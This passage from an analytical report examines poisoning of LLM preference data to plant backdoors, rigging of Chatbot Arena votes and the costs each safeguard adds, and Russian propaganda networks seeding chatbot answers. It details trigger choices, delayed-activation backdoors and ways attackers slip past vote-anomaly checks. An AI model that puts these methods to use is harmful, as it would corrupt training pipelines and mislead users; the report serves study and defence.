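Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to make a model more harmful without any trigger. An attacker would need this kind of attack to change answers for ordinary users, who won't type a secret word. It took far more poisoned data. Flipping the most influential 25% of labels had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random.

Results are similar for more recent models. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. With DPO, flipping 2% of labels, or about 850, gave the smallest model a backdoor that worked on every test prompt. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, flipping even 5% had no meaningful effect.

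Rando and Tramèr's backdoor had worked with 5% poisoning, and the difference may lie in the earlier fine-tuning. Rando and Tramèr also included their poisoned examples in that stage, although they report that the attack works without them. Sanderson and colleagues first trained their models on 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests, which probably left the reward model few harmful answers to reward. When they also poisoned 90 of those examples (2%), the backdoor worked. Poisoning only the refusal examples failed, because clean preference training afterwards removed the effect. A rater may therefore need an accomplice with access to the fine-tuning data, which would make the attack harder and increase the chance of being caught.

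A model trained with DPO can also learn a preference without acting on it much. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs for two models. After training, both models assigned the poisoned answer a higher probability than the alternative about 99% of the time. But on new prompts, one model produced the attacker's behaviour 30% of the time and the other 7%.

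Results also vary widely between models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3% of the preference pairs for 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to make them mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a prompt ended with a short trigger sentence. Averaged over the four subjects, mentions rose by 0.7 percentage points in one model and by 82 in another. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. An attacker who cannot experiment on the target model therefore has little idea of p.

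Fu and colleagues also varied the amount of poison. For Tesla and Llama 3 8B, the results fit

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoned share of the data. The formula gives mentions in 0.25% of answers at 1% poison, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. Their formula suggests otherwise, at least for this attack. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions about fourfold, so the first point achieves almost nothing. A theoretical result from 2025, which *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) summarises, also shows that an attacker who adds preference data may need a lot of it.

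The choice of trigger matters just as much. At 3% poison, the question "What do you think?" raised Llama 3 8B's mentions of Tesla by 6 percentage points, while a rare word in capitals raised them by 97. The word "please" added less than 7 points in each of the two models Fu and colleagues tried it on. A seller needs a trigger that customers type anyway, and common phrases like these often worked badly. Backdoors that Fu and colleagues trained to respond to the years 2024 and 2025 also responded to 2026 and 2027, so an attacker could plant one to take effect later.

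Raters have less influence over reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, but an attacker can still supply the tasks. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that 200 poisoned tasks were enough to plant a backdoor that defeats safety training, regardless of dataset size. If that result holds for commercial models, bribing a company that writes training tasks could be a better investment than bribing raters.

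### An ordinary user with a feedback button

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot user could teach a model something false by rating its answers, even though the user can't choose what it writes. The simulated user writes prompts that sometimes lead the model to give the wanted answer, then rates that answer up.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 of them poisoned. One false claim was that an invented animal called a wag exists. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions. The simulated user's attack raised this to 51%, or to 65% when the user included the question of interest in each prompt. When the attacker had privileged access and could put false answers directly into the training data, the rate was 97%. The model's general ability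 hardly changed. Its score on a short test of general knowledge was 63.2% before the privileged attack and 62.9% after it, and about 60% after the user's attack.

The multiple-choice results make the attack look more useful than it is, because each question shows the model the false statement. When Hillel and colleagues asked the model directly what a wag was, the user's attack failed, even with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. In a preliminary test with 5,000 out of 10,000, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The results also depended on the training method. The main experiments used one designed for single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Under DPO, the model chose the false statement only 11% of the time, far less than 51% or 65%, though Hillel and colleagues call the two results comparable.

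Insecure code was the exception. With only 200 poisoned examples, the model left out a check that a program is talking to the right server in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests. The model could already write code without this check, so the feedback only had to make it do so more often. But to profit from the flaw, an attacker must also intercept the program's internet traffic, which few people can do on a large scale.

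### How much of the feedback one user could supply

Two hundred ratings might take one person an afternoon, but supplying 10% of a large developer's feedback would take far longer. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose how many ratings they train on. If a developer used 1 million, 10% would be 100,000 ratings. At one minute each, those would take one person about ten months of full-time work.

An attacker may not need to poison 10% of the feedback. When Hillel and colleagues planted false financial news, success depended mostly on the absolute number of poisoned examples. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. If 100 poisoned ratings worked as well among 1 million ordinary ones, a single user could succeed. But that is a hundred times as much ordinary feedback as in the experiment, and the 73% comes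 from multiple-choice questions.

The simulation also leaves out anything a developer might do to the ratings before training on them. If the developer trains on a random 1% of ratings, the user has to submit about 20,000 to get 200 into the training data. The developer could also limit how many ratings it uses from each account or remove near-identical prompts. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching how fast ratings arrive and whether they suddenly shift in one region or range of internet addresses. Two hundred similar prompts about the same obscure animal would probably stand out. An attacker could reword them and spread them over many accounts, but that takes more time and money. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test safeguards that commercial systems may have.

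### The cost in labels and wages

The table converts the attacks into working time, assuming that each label takes one minute and that raters earn $15 an hour. Neither figure comes from a survey. The last column changes in proportion to the wage.

| Attack | Poisoned labels | Hours | Pay at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim through user ratings (Hillel and colleagues) | 200 | 3.3 | None |
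| Backdoor in the reward model only (Rando and Tramèr) | 212 | 3.5 | $53 |
| Backdoor through DPO (Sanderson and colleagues) | 850 | 14 | $213 |
| Backdoor in the final model (Rando and Tramèr) | 2,130 | 36 | $530 |
| Harmful answers without a trigger (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 10,600 | 177 | $2,650 |
| Longer answers (Wang and colleagues) | 16,500 | 275 | $4,125 |

A person who poisons web pages pays to place the text, but a paid rater receives the amount in the last column. The rater's direct cost is about zero if they could earn the same elsewhere, since the pay only makes up for the time spent, and negative if they have no other job that pays as well. The main difficulties are getting hired and the risk of dismissal.

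Suppose a rater wants to plant the backdoor that needs 2,130 labels. Passing the developer's screening takes 10 unpaid hours, worth $150. The rater has a 20% chance of being caught and losing 500 hours of future work, worth $7,500, so qL is $1,500. The total expected cost is $1,650, about nine-tenths of it from the risk of dismissal. If the attack has a 10% chance of success, V* is $16,500. For a rater with no other source of income, the $530 in pay counts as a gain, which lowers V* to $11,200. For a specialist on $50 an hour who could find equally good work elsewhere, V* is $55,000, because the specialist would lose more pay if dismissed. Test questions with known answers would raise q and therefore V*.

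One rater may not be able to supply enough labels, however much the attacker pays. In this example, the rater has to do 5% of all the labelling and falsify every label. If 200 people share the work equally, each supplies only about 213 labels, so the attacker needs ten raters who falsify everything, or fifty who falsify one label in five. Ten raters would each want at least $1,500 to cover the risk to their jobs, or $15,000 in total. If each person approached has a 5% chance of reporting the offer, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will do so. An insider who can edit the contractor's database can falsify enough labels alone, and is therefore more valuable to the attacker than many raters.

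In all of these experiments, researchers poisoned copies of datasets for models with at most 32 billion parameters, and no developer was checking the labels. There seems to be no published experiment on a frontier developer's live feedback pipeline, and no record of what anyone has earned by poisoning one. The 10% chance of success and the 20% chance of being caught are therefore guesses, and V is unknown.

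## Simulations of vote manipulation on model leaderboards

Preference labels are also used to rank models publicly. On Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names and records the vote. It ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, which gives each AI model a score. Someone who rigs these votes doesn't have to wait for a developer to train a model, and can watch the ranking to see whether the attack is working.

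Developers can also train on leaderboard votes, such as the public set of more than 100,000 LMArena votes that Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used in *Leaderboard Hacking*. They have a reason to do so. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A rigged vote in such a set acts as a false preference label. Developers may also reuse the prompts to test later models, in which case prompts that an attacker chose to favor one model will also favor similar models.

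### Votes and interactions

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) calculated what an attacker would need to move a model up the ranking. The team, which included Chatbot Arena staff, simulated the attack on a copy of the site's records containing 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users.

The attacker first has to identify which model wrote each answer. Asking a model its name often works, but the site discards votes when an answer reveals the name. Huang and colleagues instead collected 50 answers per model to each of 200 prompts and trained a simple classifier on the words in them. The classifier identified the target model more than 95% of the time on well-chosen prompts. The attacker then sends those prompts to the site, votes for the target whenever it appears, and doesn't vote otherwise.

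In the simulation, moving a version of GPT-4o from third place to first took 1,668 votes but 110,000 interactions (prompts sent, whether or not the attacker then voted). The attacker needs so many interactions because the site picks the models. With about 129 models and two in each battle, a given model appears in roughly 1 battle in 65, so the attacker skips voting in nearly all battles. The 1,668 votes also seem to exclude those cast by mistake. If the classifier wrongly identifies the target in 5% of the battles where it is absent, as the simulation assumes, the attacker also casts about 5,400 misdirected votes.

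| Model's starting place | Goal | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd | 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th | 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th | 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 129th | 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

Low-ranked models are easier to move because they have fewer honest votes to outweigh. Even the 1,668 votes are only 0.1% of the full record, far below the 2% to 5% of false labels needed to plant backdoors in the experiments on preference data. Rigging on this scale would probably have little effect on a model trained on all the votes.

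### What each safeguard adds to the cost

Huang and colleagues put the cost of the attack at

C = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

where N is the number of actions, m is the number of actions the site allows per account, c_account is the price of an account, c_action is the cost of one action and c_detector is the one-time cost of building the classifier. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts.

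With no safeguards, an attacker needs only one free account and each action costs almost nothing, so the only real expense is the classifier. Collecting answers to one prompt from 30 models cost at most $2.20 at the time, or $440 for 200 prompts. This estimate doesn't apply to the live site, which already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users. Its operators were also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test to distinguish people from bots.

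Huang and colleagues give a dollar figure for only one safeguard, a rule that rejects or discounts repeated prompts. It would cost the attacker about $2.20 more per action, because each new prompt requires new training data. For the other safeguards, they identify which part of the formula changes. The table's figures for those safeguards are based on 110,000 interactions and two assumed prices, $1 for an account and 0.2 cents for solving a CAPTCHA.

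| Safeguards | Total cost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | $440 |
| Login only | $441 |
| CAPTCHA on every interaction | $660 |
| Login, with 100 interactions per account | $1,540 |
| Login, with 10 interactions per account | $11,440 |
| New prompt for every vote | $3,670 |
| New prompt for every interaction | $242,000 |

Requiring a login adds only a dollar to the cost of an attack unless the site also limits what each account can do, and a limit is useless if accounts are free. Huang and colleagues suggest the median user's activity as one possible limit. Users in their data cast an average of 3.5 votes, so a limit of 10 would inconvenience some honest users but probably not most.

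The number of different prompts an attacker needs to get around a rule against repeated prompts depends on which prompts the site checks. If it checks only prompts that lead to a vote, the attacker can reuse one until the target model appears, vote, and move on to the next, which takes 1,668 different prompts. If the site checks every prompt sent, the attacker needs 110,000.

Detecting unusual voters shortens the life of an account, which lowers m. Huang and colleagues calculate how probable a user's series of votes would be for an ordinary voter, and flag the user if fewer than 1% of simulated ordinary voters have a series that improbable. This catches an attacker who votes at random in battles without the target model, but not one who follows the public ranking in those battles. To catch the second kind, the site could publish slightly false scores and look for voters who follow them. Larger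 distortions would catch more attackers but make the ranking less useful. Even if all 477,322 users were honest, a 1% threshold would flag about 4,800 of them.

None of this stops an attacker who hires real people. At a minute per interaction and $15 an hour, 110,000 interactions would cost $27,500 in wages, plus $440 for the classifier. With a limit of 10 interactions per account, the attacker would need 11,000 people, and they probably wouldn't all keep quiet.

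A company promoting its own model has an easier task because it can recognise the model's answers at almost no cost, either by logging them or by hiding a watermark in them. The rule against repeated prompts, which raises an attacker's costs more than any other safeguard in the table, therefore adds almost nothing to the costs of such a company, which has the most obvious motive to attack.

Classifiers have also improved since. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell 25 models apart, which named the right one about 79% of the time on prompts it had never seen. An attacker with a classifier like that doesn't have to pay $2.20 for each new prompt. Image models may be harder to identify. According to *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026), recognising the model behind one image with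 about 85% accuracy costs around $5.40.

### Votes between other models

Min and colleagues showed that the attacker doesn't have to sit out 98% of battles. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote on any pair can affect the score of a model that wasn't in the battle. For example, if the target is just behind a rival, a vote against the rival in another battle lowers the rival's score and may let the target pass it.

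Min and colleagues simulated vote rigging using about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. With 20,000 rigged votes, an attacker who voted only for the target gained about 4 places on average, and one who voted in every battle gained about 10. The second strategy still gained 5 or 6 places when the target never appeared. Adding 100,000 honest votes cast at the same time reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place. A vote in this study is what Huang and colleagues call an interaction, so the 20,000 is comparable to their 110,000, not their 1,668.

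In the more detailed tests, however, the target started in about 92nd place. Climbing ten places from there is probably worth much less to a developer than climbing one place at the top, where models have more votes and are harder to overtake.

The same paper tested defences against both kinds of attacker. Suspending users who abstained 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from voting only for the target. The check for unusual voters caught one version of the every-battle attack, until the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes honestly. Detection then fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain. A second version was hard to detect even without honest votes mixed in. Min and colleagues also tried discarding any vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results, but the attacker still gained 6 or 7 places. This filter also discards honest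 votes, since a model with a 25% chance should win a quarter of its battles and none of those wins would count.

An attacker who could choose the battles would need far fewer votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing 3 votes, deleting 5 or adding 9 was enough to change the top model in a set of 57,477 votes. An ordinary voter can't reverse other people's votes or choose which models to compare, so these figures apply to someone with access to the database. They also depend on a near-tie at the top. On a leaderboard for models that interpret images, reversing 25 votes changed the leader, but adding votes equal to 5% of the total did not.

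### The Borda count

Fleisig and colleagues trace these weaknesses to the Borda count, an old voting rule in which each voter ranks all n candidates, giving n points to the first, n − 1 to the second and so on, and the candidate with the most points wins. Bradley–Terry scores implicitly rank models the same way, by how often voters prefer each one to the others on average. The two rankings match exactly if every pair of models is compared equally often, which is not the case on a live leaderboard.

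Suppose voters give three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third. If 55 voters rank three models B, A, C and 45 rank them A, B, C, B gets 255 points and A gets 245. If 11 of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B drops to 244 and A wins, even though those voters changed only how they ranked B against C.

Entering an extra candidate can have the same effect even if everyone votes honestly. If only A and B compete, B wins by 155 points to 145. Suppose A's developer enters C, a slightly worse copy of A, and A's 45 supporters rank it between A and B while everyone else ranks it last. A now wins by 245 points to 210. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic nomination.

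Their third tactic, strategic prompting, relies on every vote counting equally, whatever the prompt. If model A wins 45% of 1,000 battles against model B but tends to win 80% of battles in Hungarian, an attacker can bring A level with B by adding 167 Hungarian prompts and voting honestly. A check for dishonest voters would not detect this, though a site might notice the sudden increase in Hungarian prompts.

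Fleisig and colleagues simulated all three tactics with 55 models.

| Tactic | Most the attacker could add | Largest rise | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting, recalculating the scores for each vote | 10,000 votes | 20 places | Logins and checks on voters |
| Strategic voting by a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places | Logins and checks on voters |
| Strategic prompting | 10,000 prompts | 15 places | Equal weight for each group of similar prompts |
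| Strategic nomination | 10 copies of a model | 15 places | Less weight on models that rank low |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both of the above | 45 places | Both of the above |

The simple rule is to vote for the target when it appears and for the weaker model when it doesn't. This rule put 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the slower method. The 45-place rise is an extreme case, as only nine models rose more than ten places under the combined attack. Rigging 10,000 votes is a lot, at about a tenth of the dataset, but rises of two or three places took less than 2% of it.

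The defence against nomination replaces Borda points with 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. In the example with three models, 31 of A's supporters would then have to lie instead of 11. On the LMArena data, a version of this rule cut the largest rise due to nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Fleisig and colleagues also cite research on real elections in the Pacific island states of Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count in some elections, and Nauru, which uses the fractional version. Politicians use the same tactics in both countries, apparently with much less success in Nauru.

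Another proposal is to stop people from viewing many battles without voting, but this may achieve little on its own. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, an attacker who voted at random whenever the target was absent needed 192,000 interactions to move a model from fifth place to first, slightly fewer than the 206,000 needed by an attacker who abstained in those battles.

LMArena's main text leaderboard has since grown to more than 5 million votes and about 300 models. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, so the attack that needed 1,668 votes would now need about 5,000. If the site picked models evenly, the attacker would need about 750,000 interactions to cast them. But the operator shows the best models more often. If the target appeared in a tenth of battles, 50,000 interactions would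 be enough, so a developer whose model is already near the top would need the fewest interactions.

### What a higher rank is worth

Fleisig and colleagues write that rankings affect which models people use, how much publicity and funding a company gets, and ultimately its revenue, but they don't measure these effects. Min and colleagues mention "substantial promotional benefits", and Singh and colleagues mention the leaderboard's influence on the press and the industry, but neither group estimates what these are worth in money.

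To test whether a higher rank itself brings in customers, researchers could compare models that are almost tied, where chance decides which is listed first. If a handful of votes can change the leader, such ties should be common enough to study. A jump in sign-ups for whichever model came first would be fairly good evidence that the rank caused it. Comparing the revenue of high-ranked and low-ranked models wouldn't settle the question, because a good model attracts both votes and customers.

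Without such a study, researchers can calculate only the break-even value, V*. Suppose a developer pays $28,000 for hired voters and a classifier, has a 50% chance of reaching first place, and runs a 10% risk of an exposure that would cost it $5 million in business. Then V* is $528,000/0.5, or about $1.06 million, with 95% of that due to the risk of exposure. An enthusiast or investor with no reputation to lose would break even at $56,000. All these inputs except the classifier's cost are guesses, but they suggest that the risk of exposure may deter large companies from manipulating a leaderboard more than CAPTCHAs do.

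### Private testing as the alternative

A safer way for a developer to raise its rank may be to test many private versions of a model on the arena and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues examined records of 2 million battles and found that a few companies had done this. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the arena's data, respectively, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) shared 29.7%. The researchers want the operator to ban the withdrawal of scores and cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time.

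LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for. It estimates the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It objects that a claimed boost of more than 100 points comes from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of noise. It also points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the jump in win rate there is weak evidence of how people would vote.

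The benefit depends mostly on how many votes each version gets before the developer chooses one. LMArena quotes a margin of error of 27 points for one privately tested model. If 27 identical versions each had that margin, the luckiest would score about 28 points too high. On the arena's scale, a lead of 28 points means winning 54% of battles, a lead of 11 means 51.6%, and a lead of 100 means 64%. LMArena's low estimate is therefore plausible for versions with many votes but too low for versions with few. LMArena is right that new votes remove the error, but a developer may get most of its publicity in the first days after release. LMArena has since promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it gets 2,000 new votes, if the developer tested more than ten versions in parallel.

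Neither side is neutral, since many of the critics work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena is defending its own product. But they agree that developers are allowed to test many versions privately and choose the best. This costs a large company little and carries no penalty. For a company with dozens of versions to test, rigging votes probably wouldn't add enough to what private testing achieves to justify the risk of a scandal. Private testing isn't an alternative for a small developer with one model, or for an outsider who wants to demote a competitor.

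Meta's tests of 27 versions are also the closest evidence here of what a rank is worth, since a company would be unlikely to run them if it thought the score was worthless. But they can't be used to estimate that value, because Meta also learned from them which version people preferred.

In a note in Huang and colleagues' paper, Chatbot Arena stated in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. It did not mention rigged votes in its later reply to Singh and colleagues. The January statement is some evidence that nobody had manipulated the leaderboard, because the operators had known about the attack since August 2024 and could search their own records. It is weaker evidence that there were no careful attackers, who can mix in enough honest votes to escape most of the checks that researchers have tried.

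## Manipulation observed in deployed systems

Chatbot Arena's operators can search their own voting records for signs of an attack, but outsiders can't search an AI company's training data. Most evidence about deployed chatbots therefore comes from people who asked them questions and read the answers. Those answers can show that a chatbot repeats planted material, but they seldom show whether it came from training or from a web search, and they can't show what whoever planted it gained.

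### The Pravda network

The best-known case is a group of about 150 websites that publish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced them to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, describes the network in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The sites copy from Russian state media, officials and friendly influencers instead of doing their own reporting. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that they publish 3.6 million articles a year.

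Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the network publishes for AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming", although its researchers claim only a "potential intent" in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The best evidence of intent is a talk that John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, gave to Russian officials in January 2025. He told them that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", but it is unclear whether he helps run the network.

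Nobody has published the network's budget. If automatically copying and translating an article costs one cent, a year's output of 3.6 million articles costs $36,000. If the articles average 500 tokens, they contain 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.018% of a training set of 10 trillion. This is 18 times the share of medical misinformation in Alber and colleagues' experiment. However, the network's articles cover many subjects, and developers usually remove duplicate text. The articles could still affect trained models, but no one has demonstrated such an effect.

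The articles may also reach training sets indirectly, through Wikipedia. Its contributors have repeatedly cited the network's sites, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*. Each citation puts only the sentence it supports into Wikipedia, but developers tend to trust Wikipedia more than an unknown news site.

### Why two audits disagreed

In early 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. It used three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 34% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and did neither in 18%.

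Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported a much lower rate. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim.

Much of the gap comes from what each group counted. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it urged caution about the claim, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. The two audits are much closer on a simpler measure, the share of answers that linked to the network (12% and 8%).

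The wording of the questions also matters. A third of NewsGuard's requests were attempts to get misinformation, and it does not break down its results by type of request. If all 150 of those attempts had succeeded, they would account for nearly all of the 151 answers that repeated a claim. Some ordinary questions also drew false answers, since four chatbots repeated a story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump when NewsGuard asked whether it had happened. But six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise of the question "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" When Alyukov and colleagues asked instead whether he had banned it, the answers contained no links to the network, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

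The second audit came almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its results, so developers had time to fix the failures NewsGuard described. The second audit's effective sample is also smaller than its 416 answers suggest, because they cover only 13 questions, with 32 answers to each.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources barely cover. Three of their questions concerned claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and no answer to those questions linked to the network. Of the 34 answers with links, 14 were to questions borrowed from NewsGuard and 20 were to questions about obscure stories, such as alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. They argue that if the network had "groomed" the models, its sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

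This is good evidence that the network hasn't changed what the chatbots say on well-covered subjects. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, because a publisher of 3.6 million articles a year will fill many voids, whether or not it targets them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids but think this network copies too indiscriminately to be doing so. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that some false stories reach chatbots after spreading widely among human readers, while others come from deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. Data voids explain the links better than they explain the false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a link to the network as support. Gemini gave two-thirds of those 21 answers, while nearly all the links to the network came from Copilot.

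Neither audit is evidence of poisoned training data. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot cited an article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the results came out. It must have found the article by searching the web, so this was retrieval manipulation. A better test for poisoning would be to turn off web search and compare models trained before and after the network began publishing in 2022.

### Audits in 2026

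More recent audits have covered other sources of propaganda. Demos, a British think tank, tested AI models on 50 claims from a fake human rights group that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, founded in 2021. One claim was that Ukraine processes dead soldiers into meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning the sanctions against the group, and 52% rejected the claims. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that had been available only to developers. Mistral, a French developer, also distinguished the raw model that Demos tested from its finished product.

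*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study by the nonprofit Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on data voids. The two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. One question asked whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Mistral gave four different kinds of answer in eight attempts, from a flat yes to saying there was no evidence. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation.

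| Audit | Questions | Answers | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 450 from 10 chatbots | Claim repeated, even with a caution | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 questions, 5 of them NewsGuard's | 416 from 4 chatbots | Claim confirmed | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | 50 claims in 3 languages | About 3,000 from 5 models | Claim endorsed or treated as legitimate | 16.6% |
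| GDI, 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 128 from each of 2 models | Claim repeated | 70% and 71% |
| GDI, 2026 | The same | The same | Claim presented as true | About 20% for Claude, 34% for Mistral |

The number of answers in the Demos audit comes from InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The percentages in the last row combine two GDI figures, the share of answers that repeated a claim and the share of those that presented it as true.

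Two other audits counted citations. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British research group, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine. Nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. But a chatbot can cite a well-known state broadcaster such as RT without any manipulation. The German broadcaster NDR asked chatbots 30 questions, and they cited the Pravda network twice, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

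The rates can't be read as a trend because they depend so much on the questions. They suggest that an attacker's chance of success, p, is highest on subjects that nobody else writes about. Few people ask about those subjects, so V is low. If 300 people a month ask a chatbot about Volnoye and a third of them get a false yes, the propagandist misleads 100 people a month. The attacker can raise V by first spreading a story on social media, so that people ask a chatbot whether it is true.

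GDI also tested whether blocking known propaganda sites would help, by giving Claude a list of 191 to exclude. The number of answers for which Claude had found one of those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that the same claims reach chatbots by other routes. If so, a single network may have less effect than its number of citations implies.

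### What propagandists got for their money

Website traffic is one of the few direct measures of a propagandist's gain. Chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned Russian sites between October and December 2025, according to 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*. RT received more than 88,000 of them from ChatGPT, a tiny number compared with the hundreds of millions of views it gets from elsewhere. Some of those users had probably asked for RT's view, so manipulation did not cause all of these visits.

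Claude supplied almost 10% of the referrals to News Pravda, one of the Pravda network's sites. A site with about 1,000 visitors a month would gain at most 100 that way. If the whole network costs $36,000 a year and gains 100 visits a month from chatbots, each visit costs $30, far more than a visit from an ordinary online advertisement. If 100,000 people a month instead read the network's claims in chatbot answers without clicking, the cost is 3 cents per reader. No one outside the AI companies knows which figure is closer to the truth, and none of these audits measured whether readers believed the claims.

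Seventy-three files leaked from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor under Western sanctions, show what such operators promise their clients. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes a plan called Project 2026 that went beyond spreading fabricated stories on social media. Diario Financiero's *Archivos filtrados revelan el plan de Rusia para influir en la IA* gives further details from the same files. For Germany, the agency claimed to have created 200,000 web pages and set monthly targets of editing 100 articles and "training" six AI platforms. In Armenia, reporters found three imitation Wikipedias set up before the June 2026 election. Their web host suspended them, and the prime minister the Russian operation had targeted won easily.

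Those targets measure activity, and an agency can meet them without changing anyone's mind. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. For a contractor, V may be next year's contract, and p may be the chance of persuading the client that the work succeeded. A campaign that fails to influence chatbots could still make money for the people who run it.

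Israel is involved as well as Russia. Gault (2026) reports in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* that an Israeli-funded think tank publishes AI-written essays to attract chatbots and influence their answers. In September 2025 an American firm, Clock Tower X, disclosed a $6 million contract to work for Israel that included publishing websites to influence how GPT models frame their answers. The contract also covered social media, so the amount spent on chatbots is unknown.

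A state with influence over a developer does not need to plant poisoned data. Centrum.cz describes a test in which Alice, an assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian-language answers. The Western models in the same test answered 86% to 95% of questions correctly. The test had only seven questions, but the difference is large.

### Companies that want recommendations

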